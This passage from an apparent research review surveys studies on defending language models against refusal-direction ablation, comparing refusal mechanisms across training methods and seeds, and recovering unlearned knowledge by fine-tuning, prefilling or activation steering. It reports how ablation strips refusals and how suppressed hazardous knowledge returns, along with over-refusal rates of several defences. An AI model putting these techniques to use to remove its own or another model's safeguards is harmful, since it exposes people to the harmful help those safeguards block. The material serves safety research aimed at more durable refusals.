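DeepRefusal was much weaker here on Llama 3 than in the original paper, which reported 0.2%. Embedding-space training doesn't simulate the removal of any direction, yet it beat DeepRefusal on average (5.5% compared with 11.9%). Taken alone, these results suggest that simulating the removal isn't necessary.

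But some of the low scores come from models that refuse far too much. On 50 harmless prompts that sound harmful, Llama 3 complied 18% of the time after embedding-space training and 26% after training on safety-recovery examples, compared with 92% after fail-closed training. A model that refuses this often may keep refusing after an ablation because there was so much refusal to remove. Fail-closed training is the only method in the table that combines low attack success on all four models with fairly few false refusals on most of them.

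ReFAT is missing from the comparison because Coalson and Hong couldn't reliably reproduce its published results. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a wider evaluation in *INSEP* and found that stronger attacks still succeed against several published defences, including ReFAT.

### Longer and more varied refusals

A simpler approach than simulated removal is to change the refusals themselves rather than the conditions under which a model learns them. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), who also developed ROSI, suspected that ablation works so well because ordinary refusals are short and formulaic, which gives them a compact signature in the activations.

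They fine-tuned three instruct models on 4,289 harmful requests paired with extended refusals, mixed with a slightly larger number of harmless examples. An extended refusal has a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then an ethical explanation. The next table shows the percentage of 550 harmful requests that received safe answers.

| Model | Ordinary | Ordinary, ablated | Extended | Extended, ablated |
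|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 96.7 |

Ablation lowered the ordinary models' safety scores by 78 to 80 points and the extended-refusal models' scores by at most 9.1. However, it did more harm to the extended-refusal models' other abilities. The share of coherent answers fell from 100% to 89.1% for Llama, and MMLU scores dropped by about 5 points for both Llama and the smaller Qwen model. Abu Shairah and colleagues interpret this as a sign that refusal had become entangled with general ability, so that removing one harms the other. Incoherent answers could inflate the safety scores, but not by enough to change the result. Even if every incoherent answer from Llama had been counted as safe, about 82% of its answers would still be both safe and coherent.

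Their explanation of the mechanism is less well supported. They measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts and found that ablation shrank it less in the extended-refusal models. They argue that these models still refuse because they can still tell the two kinds of prompt apart. For Llama, however, the distance after ablation was 83.3 in the ordinary model and 61.0 in the extended-refusal one. The ordinary model complied despite the larger distance, so distance alone can't be what preserves refusal.

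The order of the answer might matter instead. An extended refusal opens with a neutral description and declines only afterwards. A direction computed at the end of the prompt may mostly control how the answer opens. If so, ablating it would leave a later refusal untouched, and the training would have moved the decision later without spreading it over more directions. Training on the same three parts with the refusal first would distinguish the two explanations. The study also has no control group trained on short refusals to the same requests, although ReFAT's "refusals only" results suggest that short refusals would often not have been enough.

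*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) more directly supports the idea of a compact signature. In a small OLMo 2 model, refusals that start alike produced training gradients and activation changes concentrated in a few dimensions, and varied openings could spread them out. This spread is measured by stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared value. Singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give 102/100, or about 1, because one direction dominates, while three equal values give 3. Where varied openings raised the stable rank, ablation removed fewer refusals. Variety may therefore matter more than length. Huang and colleagues also found that models trained on more varied safe answers lost their safety more slowly.

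### Safety from pretraining

Developers can also build in safety much earlier, by changing the text that a base model learns from. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested a series of 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on different text. One had learned from unfiltered text and another only from text that a classifier rated safe. The rest had learned from the safe text with additions: unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones, tags marking harmful content, and dialogues containing refusals.

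| Pretraining data | Refusal of harmful requests after ablation |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | Fell |
| Safe text only | Fell |
| Safe and rewritten text | Fell sharply from the highest starting level |
| Safe and rewritten text, with tags | Fell slightly |
| Safe and rewritten text, with refusals | Fell less than without them |
| All of these combined | Fell least |

The model that refused most before ablation did not refuse most after it. In the study by Guo and colleagues, a perfect safety score likewise failed to predict durability. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the signal more widely. They also describe training on refusals alone as fragile, but none of the checkpoints in the series isolates the effect of that training.

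The test used only 100 prompts, 50 of them harmful. A refusal rate of 80% on 50 prompts has a margin of about 11 points either way, so the smaller differences between neighbouring checkpoints may not be real. As described in the paper, the ablation procedure centres harmful and harmless activations on their own averages before it looks for a main direction, which would subtract the difference that defines the refusal direction. The edit did remove many refusals from several models, so the description may be imprecise. If it is accurate, some checkpoints may have survived because the edit missed their refusal direction. That could also explain why Qwen3 14B lost no refusals, though this result also fits Winninger's finding that the larger Qwen3 models keep most of their refusals when one direction is removed.

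### Blocking a direction or deleting it

A permanently ablated model and a model under temporary ablation can start training with the same behaviour. Both comply with harmful requests and give refusals a low probability, so the first training step on a refusal pushes both models equally hard towards refusing. They differ in which weight changes can reduce the loss.

Temporary ablation completely cancels any update that makes a weight matrix write along the refusal direction again, just as a second ablation cancels a ROSI edit. Such an update can't lower the loss, so there is no gradient towards it, and training has to produce refusals without using that direction.

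Permanent ablation changes the weights only once, before training, so the matrix can change again during training, and the same update now brings the old signal back. Restoring that signal may even be the easiest solution, since Kabir and Tiganj found that the later layers of ablated models still respond strongly when the removed component is put back. Starting from an ablated model therefore creates pressure to refuse by any available means, including the old signal, while temporary ablation creates pressure to refuse without it.

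The effect of temporary ablation on training is also easily weakened. DeepRefusal leaves three quarters of the activations untouched at p = 0.5, so a later layer can still learn to write the direction back after it has been ablated in an earlier one. Blocking a direction also discourages the use of that direction only, which is why the model trained at p = 0.3 could switch to another that was just as easy to remove. Fail-closed training counters this by blocking each new direction in turn.

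The probe-trained Llama withstood a fresh ablation even though its training didn't block the old direction, but it hardly ever refused before that ablation. A fairer comparison would be to train an ablated model and its original on the same written refusals, each with and without the old direction blocked, and then compute and ablate a new direction in all four resulting models. If the argument about gradients is right, blocking should matter more than whether the model was ablated before training, and the ablated model trained without blocking should lose its refusals again.

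## Whether separately trained refusals share one mechanism

Two models can refuse the same requests but compute those refusals in different ways. The clearest sign of this would be that the same internal change disables refusals in one model but not the other. The difference between them also has to be larger than the difference between two models with the same safety training, because training rarely produces exactly the same model twice.

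Moving refusals to a new direction is a smaller change than giving them a new kind of mechanism. In the DeepRefusal model trained at p = 0.3, for example, refusals had moved to a new direction but still depended on a single one.

### Three ways to compare refusals

The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity between two models' refusal directions. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6. This comparison is meaningful only if both models use the same coordinates. Models fine-tuned from one base model mostly do, but separately pretrained models don't, because each pretraining run arranges its activations differently. Low similarity is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Joad and colleagues found 11 refusal directions that acted much like a single control.

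Researchers can also compare circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a behaviour. They usually measure overlap by dividing the number of components in both circuits by the number in at least one. If two circuits of ten neurons share four, they contain 16 different neurons in total, so the overlap is 4/16 = 0.25. Two random circuits that each contained 1% of a model's neurons would have an overlap of about 0.005. But even circuits with no neurons in common could send the same signal to the same later layers.

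The third test is causal. Researchers ablate model A's refusal direction from model B and count the refusals that remain. If B refused 98 of 100 harmful requests before and refuses 10 afterwards, its refusals depend on something that A's direction captures. A failed transfer is harder to interpret. Let a and b be the two directions, each of length 1, with cosine similarity c. Ablating a turns a signal along b into b − c·a, and the part of it that still lies along b is

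b · (b − c·a) = 1 − c²

When c = 0.6, 64% of the signal survives, and when c = 0.9, 19% survives. Two fairly similar directions may therefore not be able to substitute for each other, even if the same later layers respond to both.

### Three training methods on closely matched data

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) tests how much the training method matters by training three base models in three ways: supervised fine-tuning on plain answers, supervised fine-tuning on answers preceded by reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. Both kinds of supervised fine-tuning used 16,000 harmless prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts.

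The table shows the success rate of 420 harmful prompts, most of them disguised, and the rate of false refusals on 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, both in percent.

| Model | Measure | Base model | Plain answers | With reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Attack success | 65.5 | 34.3 | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | False refusals | 6.0 | 59.6 | 42.8 | 34.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Attack success | 72.1 | 31.0 | 7.9 | 0.0 |
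| Gemma 2 9B | False refusals | 0.4 | 36.0 | 0.8 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | Attack success | 33.3 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | False refusals | 17.2 | 62.4 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three families, the directions from plain answers and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from reasoning. In Gemma, the similarity between the plain-answer and ORPO directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 through the late layers. When the team recomputed each direction from resampled prompts, the similarity between versions of the same direction mostly stayed above 0.9, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't explain the gap. By the formula above, ablating one of these two Gemma directions would leave 36% to 48% of the signal along the other, but the study doesn't report this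 test.

The team also measured which components affected refusal. They copied a component's activation from a harmless prompt into the model's processing of a harmful one, then checked how much the model's tendency to refuse changed. In Llama trained on plain answers, an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. After training on reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 had by far the largest effect and promoted refusal. Training with ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs.

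In Gemma, training on plain answers and training with ORPO both spread refusal fairly evenly over the components tested, while training on reasoning concentrated it unevenly in MLPs. In Qwen3, MLPs had the most influence on refusal under every method, but after training on reasoning, the layer 31 MLP strongly suppressed it. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem conclude that training on reasoning produces a distinct kind of refusal computation.

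Timing may explain part of that difference. The Gemma and Qwen3 models trained on reasoning write out their reasoning before they answer, so whether they will refuse may not be determined by the end of the prompt. But the Llama version often refused direct harmful requests without any visible reasoning, and its refusal direction was also distinct. The methods also shared some of their mechanism, since the same attention head in Llama worked against refusal after all three kinds of training, with effects of −0.33, −0.20 and −0.15.

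The study reports no repeats with different training seeds, so it can't separate the effect of a method from ordinary variation between runs. Some component rankings were also unstable. When the team resampled the prompts for Gemma, the new rankings correlated with the originals at an average of only 0.45 for plain answers and 0.39 for ORPO, compared with 0.93 for reasoning.

Even so, these results make it harder to compare original and recovered safety, because a different training method could change the mechanism by itself. To attribute a difference to recovery, researchers would have to use the same method and data both times.

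### The trade-off between spread, ability and correction

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem argue that refusal shouldn't depend on a few fragile components, that strengthening it shouldn't harm other abilities, and that developers should be able to correct it with small, local edits. None of their methods achieved all three goals.

One test was to push activations along the refusal direction. In Gemma trained on reasoning, a push in the best layers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 36.0% to 17.2% and left accuracy on 200 MMLU questions almost unchanged. However, this model has to write out its reasoning first, so each answer takes more compute. In Qwen3 trained on plain answers, a push of the same strength cut the jailbreak success rate from 32.8% to 5.6%, but accuracy fell from 59.0% to 30.0%. Llama's accuracy fell to between 0% and 4% under a push half as strong.

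ORPO spread refusal widely in Gemma but made the model refuse 31.6% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. Pushing whole layers away from refusal lowered the rate to 20.4%. Adjusting a single attention head didn't help.

Two of the three properties conflict almost by definition, because editing one component can't change refusal much if refusal doesn't depend on any small group of components. The conflict between ability and the other two is less obvious, and nine models can't show that it is unavoidable. The single-head test on Llama adds little evidence, because the model produced broken output even when the edit's strength was set to zero, which should have had no effect.

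### Two circuits from one checkpoint

Circuit overlap needs a baseline, and Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, provide one. Their method gives every MLP neuron an on-off switch and trains the switches while the model's weights stay fixed. It minimises

loss = (refusal loss of the circuit alone) + (compliance loss of the rest) + 0.05 × (circuit size)

The selected neurons should therefore refuse harmful requests by themselves, and the remaining ones should comply.

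In the base version of Llama 3 8B, the search found a circuit containing less than 1% of the model's neurons. The intact model refused about half of a set of harmful requests, the circuit alone refused all of them, and the rest of the model refused none. On another benchmark, removing the circuit raised the attack success rate from 48.4% to 91.2%, while removing an equal number of random neurons raised it only to 49.1%. Random removal had a much larger effect on the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, where it raised the rate from 32.7% to 64.2%. Removing the circuit from that model raised the rate to 88.7%.

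When the team repeated the search independently on the same checkpoint, the circuits overlapped by only 0.26 on average. If the circuits are equal in size, they share about 41% of their neurons. This is far more than chance would produce, but most of each circuit differs. Yu, Huang and colleagues conclude that models implement refusal redundantly, in several circuits that each work alone.

The ablation results don't quite fit that conclusion. If the other circuits were real backups, the model should still have refused after one was removed, but removing one eliminated refusal in Llama. The circuits may all depend on the neurons they share. Choosing which neurons to keep is itself a form of training, so the search may assemble refusals from parts that don't normally work together in the intact model.

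In either case, because two independent searches of one unchanged model found circuits that overlapped by only 0.26, the overlap between an original and a recovered model would have to be much lower to suggest that their circuits had diverged.

The team also tracked a circuit as they trained the Llama base model to refuse. They started each checkpoint's search from the circuit found at the previous checkpoint, which made the results easier to compare. The overlap between neighbouring checkpoints fell from 0.98 at the beginning to 0.78 after 20 checkpoints. The base model's circuit overlapped by about 0.60 with those found after several steps of training. This suggests gradual drift, but the search itself may cause some of the change. Repeating these searches on a model that isn't being trained would show how much.

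Yu, Huang and colleagues then restricted safety training to the neurons in the base model's circuit. Across four training seeds, the attack success rate for Llama averaged 5.5%, compared with 20.3% when they trained the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The existing circuit seems to be a good place to build refusals, but the rate was about 50% before training, so training random neurons also blocked many attacks. Training can evidently build refusals in many places, and a recovered model might use different neurons from the original just because its training went differently.

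### Do base models already have the refusal direction?

Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from chat models and measured it in the corresponding base models, where it also separated harmful instructions from harmless ones. This suggests that safety training uses an existing representation instead of building a new one. If so, every round of safety training might use the same direction.

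In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the reverse transfer. They computed a refusal direction from each base model and ablated it from the matching instruct model. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful requests that the instruct models refused.

| Instruct model | No ablation | Own direction ablated | Base model's direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 85 | 4 | 13 |
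| Gemma 2 9B | 98 | 0 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98 | 1 | 95 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the base direction transfers poorly in all three families, but in Qwen it lowered the refusal rate by 72 points, nearly as much as the 81 points for the instruct model's own direction. Adding it to Qwen's activations for harmless requests worked less well, raising refusals from 3% to 27%, compared with 68% for the instruct model's own direction. In Gemma and Llama, adding the base direction produced refusals in less than 10% of cases.

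The Llama comparison is weaker because the team read the base model's direction four tokens from the end of the prompt but the instruct model's at the last token. This mismatch can't explain the Gemma result, where they used the same layer and token for both models. The Qwen model is also far smaller than the other two, and with only one model in each family, it is impossible to tell whether size or training made the difference.

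As a control, Du and colleagues also computed a direction that separates true statements from false ones. In Llama, this direction was very similar in the base and instruct models, and adding the base model's version to the instruct model flipped its true-or-false judgements about as well as the instruct model's own version did. Directions can therefore transfer well between the two models, which still share much of their coordinate system, so the difference in refusal is probably real.

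The findings from Arditi and colleagues and from Du and colleagues can both be correct, because they concern different questions. Suppose the instruct model's refusal direction is (0, 1), and the base model's average activations for harmful and harmless requests differ by (4, 1). The averages differ by 1 along the instruct model's direction, so the base model already contains some of the signal. But the base model's own direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the instruct model's, so ablating it from the instruct model would leave about 94% of the refusal signal. Safety training may have picked out and strengthened a small part of what the base model already represented about harmful requests.

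The same study also compares two separately trained refusals more directly. Tülu 3 SFT comes from the same Llama base model as Meta's Instruct version, but other developers trained it on their own data. Ablating the Tülu model's refusal direction from Meta's model cut refusals from 98% to 36%. Adding the same direction made Meta's model refuse 98% of harmless requests. The two independent rounds of safety training had therefore produced partly interchangeable refusal directions.

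However, they didn't produce identical mechanisms. Ablating the same direction from the Tülu model itself cut refusals only from 99% to 79%, so that model must also refuse in ways this direction doesn't capture. Ablating Meta's direction from the Tülu model would help show how much the two have in common.

A recovered model's refusals could partly share the original mechanism. The model could use the base model's representation of harm, and even much of the original refusal direction, while also depending on something new. This fits the earlier patching results, in which restoring the lost direction brought back refusals in ablated models.

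### How much a training seed changes

Two models with the same training can also differ in which attacks break them. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in 150 models with 1 billion parameters each. The models came from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. Each pretrained model was safety-trained twice, separately, on the same safety data in a different order.

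The team sampled 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they then calculated the correlation between the rates at which the prompts got past refusal. Sampling noise would keep this correlation below 1 even for identical models, so they corrected it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Reliability measures how well one half of a model's samples predicts the other half, adjusted to the full 20 samples. If the observed correlation is 0.93 and both reliabilities are 0.945, the corrected correlation is 0.98.

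| What the two models share | Average corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Pretraining run and safety data | 0.984 |
| Pretraining data and safety data | 0.811 |
| Safety data only | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run considerably changed which jailbreaks worked, while changing the order of the safety data had almost no effect. This pattern also held with different safety data and in smaller models. Even repeating a run with its original seed gave a correlation of only 0.844 in the one dataset tested this way, because small differences in computation accumulate during training.

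The original and recovered models share a pretraining run, so the relevant correlation for recovered safety is 0.984. Anyone who claims that recovered safety has different weaknesses needs to show a correlation clearly below that. A value of 0.9 would be a large drop for models that share a pretraining run, even though it would be unusually high for models from separate runs.

Passing this test would still not show that recovery caused the difference. The 0.984 figure applies to models that differ only in the order of their safety data, while recovered models often differ from the originals in both data and training method. Recovering the same ablated model several times with different seeds would help check the cause. If recovery creates its own pattern of weaknesses, the recovered models' weaknesses should be more similar to one another than to the original's. Giving the same training to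 a version that had never learned to refuse would then show whether the pattern depends on the ablation or only on the new training.

The attack that works best on a model is a less reliable guide. In pairs of models trained on the same safety data in different orders, the same jailbreak template out of 91 worked best on both models only 67% of the time, even though their overall patterns of vulnerability were nearly identical. For separate pretraining runs on the same data, the figure was 27%. If a recovered model has a different worst attack, the difference might therefore be due only to seeds and sampling. The full pattern is much more informative, since 50 randomly chosen prompts were enough to match a model to its pretraining run 98% of the time.

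These figures come from small models and an imperfect judge. The judge counted 52.8% of the jailbreak answers as failures to refuse, but a check against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. The main difference also appeared in a smaller test with human labels on four models, where the uncorrected correlation was 0.635 for models from the same pretraining run and 0.479 for models from different runs.

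Models can have different weaknesses and still refuse through the same kind of mechanism. Chang and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in 12 models from three pretraining runs on the same data. In every model, the share of plain harmful requests that got past refusal at least doubled, and in one it rose from 23% to 95%. Models from separate runs were vulnerable to noticeably different jailbreaks, but all 12 depended heavily on a single direction.

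## What the relearning of unlearned knowledge shows

Researchers trying to delete knowledge from language models have long faced the problem that a model can stop showing knowledge its weights still contain. Unlearning means training a model to lose specified knowledge, such as facts that could help someone build a biological weapon, while keeping the rest. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards to make the unwanted text less likely. Another, RMU, disrupts the model's activations on that text. Other methods train the model to give wrong answers or to reply "I don't know".

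Questioning an unlearned model can't show whether the knowledge is gone, because a rephrased question or a jailbreak sometimes brings it back. Probes can miss it too, since they read activations and not weights. Researchers have therefore fine-tuned unlearned models on a little of the forgotten material and counted the steps until the knowledge returned. Fast relearning suggests that the knowledge was still there. But without a baseline, researchers can't tell how fast relearning must be to count as evidence, and the fine-tuning itself teaches the forgotten facts again.

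### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that avoids the second problem. They start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If the true year had been 1949, complete unlearning should have left the model with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In symbols,

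I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the answer, U(θ) stands for the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, which is zero when two quantities are independent.

No one can compute this for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it. They make a model unlearn five groups of 157 facts, retrain it on four groups and test it on the fifth. The facts are chosen so that knowing some gives almost no help in guessing the others. If answers from the fifth group return, the model must have had them all along. The measure is

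recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after retraining) / (original model's accuracy after retraining)

with both accuracies taken on the fifth group.

For knowledge that Llama 3 8B had acquired in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods tested. In one test, retraining brought back much of the unlearned knowledge even after RMU had been strengthened until accuracy on unrelated material fell to 25%.

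The 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 80% on four-option questions and the unlearned model scores 70.4% after relearning, the recovery rate is 88%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from each score lowers the rate to 45.4/55, or about 83%.

The result was different for random birth years of invented people, which the team had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%. A model that had never seen these birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so the two methods may have removed nearly all of this knowledge. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easier to reverse, and warn that tests on fine-tuned facts can make an unlearning method look more effective than it is.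 Developers also add most refusal training late in a model's development, so a model's refusals may be easier to remove completely than its knowledge of history.

To check that the test can detect hidden facts, the team taught a model birth years using only the first half of its layers, then suppressed them using only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birth years raised it to 83%. A low recovery rate still doesn't prove removal, because a method could hide each fact in a different place. The test also needs facts that are independent of each other, so it can't be used for skills such as coding.

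### Sentence structure and shared suppression

Training on one fact can bring back another that the model had unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that similar sentence structure matters more to this than a shared topic, which earlier work had pointed to. Yoon, Hong and colleagues noticed that an earlier benchmark had given its more relevant training sets more update steps. When they gave each set the same number of steps and counted each run's best step, most of the advantage of relevant text disappeared. Meaningless filler brought back knowledge of Harry Potter about as well as text about wizards did.

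In their main experiment, they started with a version of Llama 2 7B Chat trained on facts about 200 invented authors, and made it forget ten of them. They then fine-tuned it on one of two sets of questions. The first set had questions about the forgotten authors' birthplaces, occupations and so on. The second had questions about other authors' full names, worded much like the questions about the forgotten names. When they had used 50 steps of gradient ascent to make the model forget, fine-tuning on the first set restored none of the forgotten names, while fine-tuning on the second restored them within a few updates.

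The pattern also held for knowledge from pretraining. A text about Harry Potter contained full or partial answers to five of the ten test questions but restored little of the unlearned knowledge. Questions worded like the test questions, but about Frodo Baggins and Sherlock Holmes, restored much more.

Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to the fixed phrases in the answers. Unlearning had suppressed "The full name of the author is" more than the name that follows. When the team supplied that opening, the model still completed the sentence with the correct name. Prefilling exploits the same weakness in refusals. Rewording the questions to be unlearned in many ways beforehand removed the names themselves. After 50 steps of this unlearning, fine-tuning on similar sentences no longer brought the names back.

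The study also compared unlearning with training a model to decline the questions, and found that the refusal training was easier to undo. The models trained to decline stopped giving the names sooner, but they recovered almost all of them within a few steps of fine-tuning. Models trained to unlearn the names with gradient ascent or NPO, a related method, recovered fewer.

*Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) suggests that unlearning suppresses many facts together. It measured how accessible the forgotten knowledge was inside each model before relearning. This measure predicted how much a model would recover, with a rank correlation of up to 0.71 among models unlearned with the same method, but it did not predict which facts would return. This result would be expected if unlearning had weakened a shared route to the facts instead of deleting them one by one.

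Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B about invented authors in five languages, then used DPO to make "I don't know" the preferred answer to questions about some of them. Activations for the same question before and after DPO were similar in the early and middle layers and diverged mainly in the late ones, where Guo and colleagues also located the loss of refusal. In a second analysis, though, the activations for Chinese questions separated as early as layer 10.

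The more convincing test reversed the suppression. The team made another copy of the model forget a different group of authors and averaged the resulting change in activations at each layer. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction g, which they subtracted from the original unlearned model's activations:

h′ = h − α‖h‖g

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, so α = 0.5 means a push half as long as the activation. Applying the push over a few neighbouring layers recovered about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma, while random pushes of the same size recovered much less. Because g came from other authors, it couldn't have supplied the missing facts. The percentages are upper bounds, since the team chose the strength of the push using the same facts it tested. The models learned these facts during fine-tuning, so knowledge from pretraining may behave differently.

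The main method in this study is itself a kind of refusal training. Xiang and colleagues see the same pattern with gradient ascent and NPO, but their strongest evidence of late suppression comes from a model that has learned to refuse.

### Suppressed or never learned

Earlier relearning tests lacked a comparison with a model that had never learned the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) provided one in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two nearly matched. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster, so its old ability was still easy to recover even after the best possible result on a behavioural test.

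The team also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the same predictions. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, and the experiment gave the same result with multiplication and division. Two models can therefore have nearly identical outputs but respond very differently to further training.

Training one model to copy another is called distillation, and Lee and colleagues turned it into an unlearning method. They first suppress the unwanted ability, then damage the weights and repair them by distillation from the suppressed model:

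damaged weights = (1 − α) × suppressed weights + αβ × random noise

With α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its value, and β sets the size of the noise. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted 500 steps of relearning as well as one retrained on filtered data, using 60–80% of the compute. The result was less impressive in Gemma 2 2B, where the team tried to remove knowledge about biological and cyber weapons. MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off.

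In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) kept knowledge of dual-use biology out of their models from the beginning by filtering text about it from the pretraining data. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and the stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as the best methods applied after pretraining withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, the activation-based method from Zou and colleagues, but it taught the filtered models nothing new about dual-use biology.

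This is strong resistance by the standards of the field, but 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the models' pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands, and suggest that good training data may be harder to obtain than compute. The filtered models could also answer questions about dangerous biology when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so they could still use facts they had not learned.

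How much filtering helps depends on how it is done. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measured how many tokens of medical text models had to be trained on to match an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with individual medical tokens removed from its data needed 13 times as many tokens as a model unlearned with RMU, while one trained without whole medical documents needed only 1.5 times as many. *DETER* (2026) uses a similar measure and tunes the learning rate of the attack, so that a badly chosen rate doesn't make a model look resistant.

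Relearning speed depends on more than stored knowledge, even when the baseline is a model that was never taught that knowledge. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) rewrote some attention weights in an unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model without changing its outputs. That model then recovered more slowly than the filtered one, although no knowledge had been removed from it.

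As a simplified example, suppose an output depends on the product of two weights. Weights of 2 and 3 give 6, and so do weights of 1 and 6. One small gradient step changes the product in proportion to the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 in the first case and 37 in the second. The second model therefore learns almost three times as fast from the same starting behaviour. The challenge shows that part of a difference in relearning speed can come from how a model's weights are arranged. It applies to particular runs with a limited training budget, so it doesn't show that filtering is useless.

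### Where removed concepts return

Relearning can also rebuild a function in a different part of the model. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned three small models to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They ranked each model's neurons by how strongly they responded to place names, deleted the top half and retrained the model. In DistilBERT, the deletion reduced the F1 score, which penalises both missed names and false alarms, from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the data, the score had recovered to 0.915.

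The next table shows how the neurons most strongly linked to place names were distributed across the last three layers, in percent, adjusted for the deleted neurons.

| Layer | DistilBERT, before | DistilBERT, after | DistilGPT2, before | DistilGPT2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.5 | 20.1 | 14.2 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 19.0 | 16.0 | 14.5 | 20.7 |
| 6 | 22.1 | 9.0 | 25.8 | 7.8 |

In both models, the concept moved away from the last layer. The neurons that came to represent it had often responded to something similar before. One neuron that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus" after retraining. In GPT-2, by contrast, the concept spread more evenly and the last layer's share rose from 0.8% to 11.2%, so the concept does not always move to earlier layers.

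Some of this movement was unavoidable, because the deletion had removed many of the neurons the model previously relied on. It is also unclear how well the ranking identified the neurons that mattered. In DistilGPT2, deleting random neurons lowered the F1 score by 0.22, while deleting the supposed place-name neurons lowered it by only 0.05. The speed of recovery is not remarkable either, since the original fine-tuning had taken just three passes.

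The study still gives direct evidence that a model can recover a function without restoring its original arrangement. A re-aligned model could use different neurons to refuse requests than the original did, and still have recovered quickly because related features survived. Directional ablation leaves the neurons in place, so it should be less likely than deleting neurons to make a function move to other neurons.

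### How far the comparison with refusal holds

Unlearning resembles both ablation, which suppresses refusal, and safety training, which suppresses harmful answers. Fast recovery is welcome after ablation, because it restores refusal, but dangerous after safety training, because it restores harmful answers.

More fundamentally, refusal is a disposition that can extend to cases outside the training data, unlike knowledge of independent facts. Training a model on some people's birthdays won't teach it a stranger's birthday. But a model that learns to refuse help with burglary may also start to refuse help with fraud, because pretraining has already taught it that both are harmful. Training on some cases and testing on others therefore can't separate recovery from new learning for refusal, although it works well for independent facts. In the experiment by Zhang, He and colleagues, training on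 one question about computer security restored refusals of many kinds. That breadth could have come from surviving safety training or from ordinary generalisation.

A model can also learn a new disposition from few examples. In the probe-training study, a Mistral model that had never learned to refuse became fairly safe on direct requests after DPO with 750 pairs. Relearning refusal from a small number of examples is therefore weak evidence that the earlier refusal survived.

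O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction between knowledge and what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to attempt harmful requests. They tested models that another team had pretrained on data with harmful text filtered out, and found that these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not for behaviour that needs no precise knowledge. This is a hypothesis, but it fits how easily models can be trained to refuse or to stop refusing.

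### The control that safety studies need

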